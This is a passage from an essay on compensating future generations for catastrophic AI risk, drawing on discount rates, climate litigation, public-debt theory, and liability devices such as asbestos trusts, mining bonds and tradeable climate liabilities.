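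One good reason to discount money is that future people may be richer, so a dollar might matter less to them. Another is that money can be invested. At 5% a year, $7.6 billion would grow to $1 trillion in a century, enough to pay for all the damage. But this second reason applies only if someone invests the money and leaves it for the victims. A developer that pays the $7.6 billion to its shareholders instead has not compensated the victims.

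Money invested at 5% a year grows about 131-fold in a century, but lives can't be invested to produce more lives. Leigh points out that discounting lives at 5% a year would make one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. The figure works out to about 39 billion, a trade-off few people would accept.

A small discount on future lives is reasonable because those people might never exist. Leigh cites Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, that risk would justify a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. Shulman and Thornley report that a US government office has told regulators to use rates of 3% and 7%, which are much higher than the risk would justify. At 7%, saving a life in ten years counts for about half as much as saving one now.

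### Future generations in climate cases

Environmental lawsuits are the best guide to how courts treat future generations. Young people have usually brought these suits, and the defendants have mostly been governments.

| Case | Who brought it | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Oposa v. Factoran*, Philippines, 1993 | Children and an environmental group, over logging licences | The children could sue for themselves and for later generations |
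| *Neubauer v. Germany*, 2021 | Young people and others, over the national climate law | The law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030 |
| *Juliana v. United States*, 2015–2025 | 21 young people, an environmental group, and a scientist acting for future generations | The courts could not provide the remedy they wanted |
| *Held v. Montana*, 2023–2024 | 16 young people, over a state law on environmental reviews | The state constitution protects a stable climate |
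| International Court of Justice opinion, 2025 | The UN General Assembly, which asked for advice | Countries have legal duties to prevent serious climate harm |

*Oposa* went furthest in recognising future people. The Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next. But the children could have sued for themselves alone, so the result didn't depend on their right to represent anyone else. The decision also only let the case continue; it didn't cancel any licences.

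Germany's Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law threatened the future freedom of people already alive, because they would face drastic restrictions later if Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030. The court required the government to plan further ahead. It added that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no basic rights of their own that anyone could enforce now.

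In *Juliana*, the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian for future generations. The plaintiffs wanted the federal government to produce a plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020, a divided appeals court accepted much of their evidence but held that such a plan was a matter for Congress and the president. The Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025 by declining to hear it.

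The plaintiffs in *Held* asked for less and could rely on Montana's constitution, which requires the state to maintain a healthy environment "for present and future generations". Montana's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that struck down limits on considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The young plaintiffs won because of harm to themselves, so the court didn't decide whether unborn people can sue.

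The plaintiffs in these four lawsuits wanted governments to change their policies, and none asked for damages on behalf of future people. A policy change can help later generations without anyone having to calculate their losses or decide who should hold their money.

The International Court of Justice came closest to discussing compensation when it advised that a country that breaches its climate duties may have to compensate injured countries that can show the breach caused the damage. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate source of claims. Its opinion isn't binding and concerns countries' claims against each other.

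These cases suggest that in a lawsuit over AI, a living child would have a much better chance than someone claiming to represent the unborn. But a child asking a court to stop a dangerous project would still have to identify a legal duty that the developer or government had broken. Few legal documents contain a provision on AI as clear as Montana's guarantee of a healthy environment.

### Whether living people's interests are enough

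Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even without counting future people. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these measures would cut the chance of a disaster killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% for ten years, this benefit is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

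The weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a judgement that nobody can check. If they reduced it by only half as much, living Americans would gain $259 billion, less than the $400 billion cost. But $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate are both deliberately cautious. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% rate, living Americans would gain about $640 billion even with the smaller reduction.

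The argument is much stronger for AI alone. Shulman and Thornley think the AI measures might cost up to $10 billion, so on their cautious assumptions, reducing the risk by 0.002 percentage points would justify the cost. Event C has about a 0.1% chance of happening in ten years, so the measures would need to remove only a fiftieth of that risk. Jones's model also supports large spending on average, though not in every simulation. Living people's interests are therefore a good reason to buy cheap precautions, but a less certain reason to buy very expensive ones.

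But they don't give a developer a reason to pay. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that few people have an interest in working for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. Someone still has to persuade a government to spend the money or make the developer spend it.

Counting only living people also leaves out some precautions. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. These would save very few people alive today but could save everyone who might live later. Precautions against harm 100 years away are left out too, since hardly anyone alive now would be there to suffer it.

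Shulman and Thornley think this omission matters less than it seems, because the first precautions remove most of the risk that spending can eliminate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total by half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point. They add that many people would pay something for the sake of future generations. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

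This works when living and future people want the same precautions, but less well when a dangerous technology offers large benefits to people alive now. Suppose an AI project had a 1% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise produce a treatment that added ten years to everyone's life. Someone who expected to live another 25 years could then expect almost 35, so she might want the project to go ahead at once. If developers could make it safe by waiting 50 years, later generations would get the treatment without the risk, but most people alive today would miss it, so their interests would be a reason to take the risk.

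## Public debt and proposals to give future people a creditor's claim

When governments borrow money, later people also pay for decisions made today. If the US government rescued the victims of event B, it would need $900 billion quickly and would almost certainly borrow it. At 3% interest, later taxpayers would owe $27 billion a year. Economists have long disagreed about whether such borrowing makes future generations poorer, and their dispute helps show how a loan differs from a risk that someone imposes on other people.

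### Whether public debt shifts costs to later people

Lerner (1961), in *The Burden of Debt*, argues that a country cannot shift a cost into the future by borrowing from its own citizens. A project uses steel and labour during construction, not when the government repays the loan. Repayment moves money from future taxpayers to future bondholders, who are alive at the same time. President Eisenhower had described a budget surplus as reducing "our children's inherited mortgage", and Lerner answers that the children will owe this money to themselves.

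Buchanan (1958), in *Concerning Future Generations*, looks at each person separately and reaches the opposite conclusion, that public debt burdens future taxpayers. People who buy government bonds do so willingly and expect to gain, so they sacrifice nothing, but later taxpayers have no choice about paying. If the government wastes the money, bondholders still receive their interest and today's taxpayers have paid nothing, so the whole loss falls on future taxpayers.

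Lerner and Buchanan disagree less than this suggests. Lerner uses "future generation" to mean the whole population at a later date, while Buchanan counts anyone alive in a later period, even the same people a year older. Buchanan also assumes that all the money for the bonds comes out of private investment. Lerner accepts that a country that invests less leaves its descendants poorer, but he doesn't think borrowing always has this effect.

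David Ricardo had argued much earlier that a loan and a tax are equivalent in principle. A person who escapes a £2,000 war tax but then owes £100 a year in interest is no richer, and if he realises this, he will consider himself £2,000 poorer straight away. Buchanan replies that someone with no property to leave has little reason to worry about taxes due after his death. Barro (1974) shows in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* that limited lifespans need not matter if each generation gives money to the next, because parents who expect their children to pay higher taxes can leave them more money to pay those taxes.

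Families could do much less to offset a catastrophe. Parents who feared event B could save more for their children, but the disaster might destroy the savings too, and no inheritance would help after event C.

Lerner argues that ordinary public borrowing doesn't burden later generations, but that people can impoverish them by destroying natural resources or by spending so little on defence that it invites attack. He also worries that a baseless fear of public debt could stop governments from protecting the future against nuclear war. If event B wrecked the economy for 60 years, it too would impoverish later generations.

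### A debt without a creditor

Other writers have applied the language of debt to AI. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) credits Petrozzino with the idea of "ethical debt", which companies build up when they deploy AI without first looking for ethical problems, and whose consequences fall on other people. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes rushed deployment as technical debt and uses Vee's phrase "borrowing against the future". These papers deal with public understanding of AI and with jobs. Treating catastrophic risk as a loan, and asking what the missing lender would have done, goes beyond what either paper argues.

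Like a government that borrows, a developer that risks catastrophic harm benefits now and may leave other people to pay later. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Pitsuwan models generations that each decide whether to try a dangerous technology. Each gains privately from trying it but shares the costs of a disaster with everyone else, so they try it too often. Every trial that ends safely also encourages the next generation to try again.

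But a lender chooses to take the risk. It can estimate the chance of losing its money, charge interest to cover it, demand security or refuse to lend. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% interest on the chip notes described earlier. The people who would bear $900 billion of event B's cost receive no interest and can't refuse the risk.

Lenders can also often act before they lose anything, whereas people whom a developer puts at risk usually can't act until an accident happens. A loan contract may require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, and let the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower doesn't, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

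The people at risk are more like guarantors than lenders, because they cover whatever the developer can't pay but don't provide any money at the start. A bank that guaranteed $900 billion against an event with a 0.1% chance of happening each year would charge at least $900 million a year.

### Where the comparison fails

Catastrophic risk is worse for future people than debt in one respect. They can reduce a debt by defaulting on it or letting inflation erode it, but neither would undo the destruction of a city.

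In other respects debt looks worse than AI. Governments often borrow to build things that last, and Buchanan accepts that future taxpayers may gain more from a project than they pay for it. AI could similarly leave later people with new medicines and much higher incomes. In *Will AI pay off the West's debts?*, Rogoff considers whether rich countries could run larger deficits now, in effect borrowing from "ultra-rich future generations", and warns against relying on it.

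These possible benefits are a good reason to build AI, but not to skip precautions. If the $200 million measure against event B left the system just as useful, later people would get the same benefits at half the risk.

The comparison fails completely for event C, which would leave no debtors or creditors. To make a developer bear part of that risk, a claim would have to pay out while people were still alive to collect.

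### Making later people pay for prevention

Public debt can also help future people by letting them pay some of the cost of protecting themselves. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) explains this with two islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island, whose people would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. But if the Windward Islanders regularly send gifts downwind, they can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as payment.

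People today leave roads, cities and other useful things to later generations. They could build fewer roads and use the money to cut emissions, without consuming less themselves. Their descendants would inherit fewer roads but a better climate, and Broome and Foley argue that everyone could gain.

Private investors choose most projects, so a government can't simply redirect the money invested in them. Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell bonds, which would raise interest rates and draw money away from the least profitable private investments. The bank would spend the money it raised on clean energy and on compensating people who lose from the change, including owners of fossil fuel reserves. Because the climate changes over centuries, the bonds might last 300 years, with carbon taxes or a share of national taxes paying the interest. Broome and Foley agree with Lerner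 that selling these bonds isn't literally borrowing from the future, since future governments would repay future people. Later generations would pay by inheriting less ordinary capital.

Rendall (2011) argues in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster* that the same kind of cost-shifting is fair. He imagines a parent with a well-paid job who buys life insurance and saves less as a result. The children will probably still be richer than the parent, and they are protected if things go badly. Similarly, rich countries could pay for climate protection by borrowing or investing less. Rendall notes that ordinary insurance wouldn't work because insurers could hardly compensate everyone after a worldwide disaster, so the money has to go toward preventing one.

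Rendall's argument fits AI quite well, since people who expect AI to be dangerous often also expect it to make survivors rich. But a government could pay for a $200 million measure out of ordinary taxes. Debt would matter more for spending on the scale of 15.8% of national output, the optimal level in Jones's model, because few voters would accept a tax that large.

Public debt could also partly compensate people for waiting. In the previous section's example, rushing an AI project could give people alive today ten more years of life, at a 1% risk of extinction. A government could borrow to pay them for a 50-year delay, but they couldn't buy a treatment that didn't exist yet. Many of them would still be worse off, so Broome and Foley's promise that nobody has to make a sacrifice wouldn't hold.

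Financing prevention with debt also means that taxpayers pay for it instead of the developer. If governments paid developers to be careful, the most dangerous ones could demand the most. Broome and Foley admit that paying polluters to stop leaves the injustice in place, but defend the payments because climate negotiators have refused to accept sacrifices. This defence is weaker for AI, because governments can regulate a few large companies much more easily than they can change how billions of people use energy.

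### Devices that create a claimant

A law can also give someone an enforceable claim against whoever creates a long-lasting risk. Some arrangements in the table already exist, while others are only proposals.

| Arrangement | Who holds the claim | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tradeable climate liabilities | Countries that suffer climate damage | Every few years, as damage occurs |
| Right to sue over risk | Anyone the risky activity adversely affects | After a successful lawsuit |
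| Asbestos trust | Victims, with a representative for those not yet ill | When a victim falls ill |
| Mining bond | A government regulator | If the company fails to restore the land |
| Nuclear decommissioning fund | A trust that can spend only on decommissioning | After the plant closes |

#### Liabilities that countries can trade

Billette de Villemeur and Leroux (2019), in *Tradable Climate Liabilities*, propose treating emissions as a debt that countries repay as the damage occurs. In each period, a country would pay

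λ × S

where S is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere that the country is responsible for, counted from an agreed date, and λ is the damage that one more tonne does in that period. If λ were $5 and S were 10 billion tonnes, the country would pay $50 billion. A country that suffered 4% of the damage would receive 4% of all the payments.

Countries could pay each other to take over these liabilities. A country that expected severe damage would pay more to transfer them than one that expected little damage would charge to accept them. Trading would produce a single price for emissions without requiring governments to agree on forecasts or discount rates. Companies could not hold the liabilities, because they might not last long enough to pay.

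This is an untried thought experiment, and its main weakness is that governments might default. A government that expects its successors to refuse to pay has little reason to cut emissions now, and higher emissions make the eventual debt harder to pay. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux suggest limiting each country's liabilities to what it can afford and denying compensation to any country that defaults. They also argue that the temptation to default is no greater than the temptation to delay a carbon tax.

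The scheme would suit AI harms that build up slowly. Like greenhouse gas emissions, a published model cannot be taken back, and criminals may go on using it for years. The country where its developer was based could owe a share of the damage each year. But it is much easier to measure a country's emissions than to trace cybercrime to a particular model.

Trading liability would work badly for event B. Suppose one country thinks the yearly chance of B is 0.1%, and so expects its liability for the full $1 trillion to cost $1 billion a year. Another thinks the chance is 0.01% and expects a cost of $100 million a year. If the first pays the second $300 million a year to take the liability, both will think they have gained. The liability would therefore tend to end up with the country that took the danger least seriously, which would probably also have saved the least to pay for it.

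#### A right to sue over the production of risk

In *Insuring the Future*, Lynch and Wells (2001) propose making companies strictly liable for the environmental risks they produce and letting anyone adversely affected sue. They object that in some cases only a government body can start legal action, which lets political pressure protect the company. They also borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's proposals to let courts accept a correlation as evidence of harm and to make industry justify itself in public.

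Proponents would require full liability insurance and prohibit any activity that could not be fully insured. They don't claim to know in advance which activities those would be, because companies and insurers have little reason to find out until the law requires full cover.

Their proposal has no track record. In the worked example, it would amount to a ban, because insurers would cover only a tiny part of event B. The same rule would have stopped nuclear power in 1957. A ban may be right for some AI systems, but a lack of insurance is weak evidence for one, because insurers also refuse small risks that are merely unfamiliar. The rule would have one clear advantage: living people could enforce it before a disaster without having to represent the unborn.

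#### A representative for future victims

American asbestos bankruptcies give people who aren't yet ill a place in the negotiations. Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because it expected claims from many thousands of people who would fall ill later. The court appointed a lawyer to represent them, and the company funded a trust that opened in 1988. Congress wrote a similar arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. A judge can protect a company from future asbestos lawsuits only if the judge appoints someone to represent later victims and the trust treats present and future claims in much the same way.

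The results have been mixed. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that asbestos trusts had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims. But the Manville trust quickly ran short of money. To leave something for later victims, it cut payments to 10% of a claim's value and then, in 2001, to 5%. Critics object that the bankrupt company often proposes the representative and may prefer someone who won't bargain hard.

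A court could use this arrangement after an AI accident whose harm appeared slowly, for example if an engineered disease caused cancer decades later. The representative could stop the first victims from taking all the money. But the court would appoint the representative after the accident, too late to influence the developer's precautions, and the trust could only divide whatever money was left.

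A legislature could instead appoint a representative for future people while the developer is still solvent, with the power to inspect the developer's safety work and demand financial security for the risks it imposes. This would give future people something close to a lender's rights. The representative would need independent funding and clear legal standards for when to act, because the people represented could not complain about poor representation.

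#### Bonds that companies post in advance

Since 1977, federal law has required American coal companies to post a bond before they start mining. If a company doesn't restore the land, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the restoration. The requirement protects future residents without anyone having to identify them.

Bonds that companies post against future damage protect people only if they are large enough and someone other than the company holds the money. Some states let coal companies promise to pay for mine cleanup instead of setting money aside, and three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. The Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged about $2,100 a well, while restoring a site cost roughly $20,000 to $145,000.

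In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a version for uncertain dangers, in which a company would post a bond equal to the worst damage that experts thought plausible. The company would get the bond back, with interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. For event B, the bond would be $1 trillion, which no developer could post.

A smaller bond would do little if only an accident could trigger it. If the developer in the worked example posted $10 billion of its own money, it would still lose $100 billion after event B. The bond would mainly stop the owners from withdrawing that $10 billion first. It would do more if the developer also lost the whole bond when an inspector found that it had skipped the $200 million measure. The measure already saves the developer $50 million a year in expected damages, so a yearly chance of detection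 above 1.5% would make it worth buying. This penalty would work even for precautions against event C, because the developer would pay while there was still someone to collect.

Posting the $10 billion bond would cost the developer $500 million a year if it could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. A $1 billion bond would cost only $50 million a year, but the chance of detection would have to exceed 15%. A large fine could give a rich developer the same incentive more cheaply. Bonds are therefore more useful for small developers, or where the law makes the company prove that it deserves its money back.

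#### Funds for costs that are certain to come

Nuclear operators know they will have to dismantle their plants. American regulators make them show in advance that they can pay, and most put money in a trust reserved for that purpose. Owners of several closed reactors, such as Maine Yankee, have used money collected from electricity customers to dismantle them. Britain's fund for eight nuclear power stations has done less well. By 2022, the estimated cost had almost doubled since the mid-2000s, to £23.5 billion, and the government had put in or planned to add more than £10 billion.

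These funds would be a poor model for event B, which probably won't happen and would cost far more than anyone could save. They would suit predictable costs a developer might leave behind. If a developer went bankrupt, for example, someone would have to keep its most dangerous model weights away from thieves and reckless buyers. A fund could pay guards and engineers to protect or destroy the weights for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on training.

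### Whether bond markets already charge for extinction

Investors who buy long-term government bonds will not be repaid if everyone dies, so interest rates might already include a charge for that risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect extinction have less reason to save, and lenders then demand higher interest. People who expect AI to make them rich also save less, because they will need the money less later. In a simple version of the standard theory, the interest rate after inflation is

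r = ρ + h + θg

where ρ measures impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer.

If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3% without any extinction risk. Event C's 0.01% chance would raise it to 3.01%, a change too small to detect among ordinary market movements. Even a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it only to 4%. But growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, would raise it to 31%. Interest rates could therefore be much better evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth than of whether they expect extinction.

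Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecaster surveys covering 89 countries. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

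Later work makes rates harder to interpret. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. In his model, this expectation raises interest rates before the AI arrives, so a high rate need not reflect a fear of extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. If that model is right, a low rate is poor evidence that investors expect nothing unusual.

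Even a perfectly accurate market would hardly deter a developer. If the developer in the worked example had $40 billion of debt, the risk of event C would add $4 million a year to its interest. Halving that risk would save the developer $2 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the reduction would be worth to people alive today. A rival with the same debt would save just as much without doing anything. Lenders would keep the extra interest, and the people whose lives were at risk would have no claim to it.
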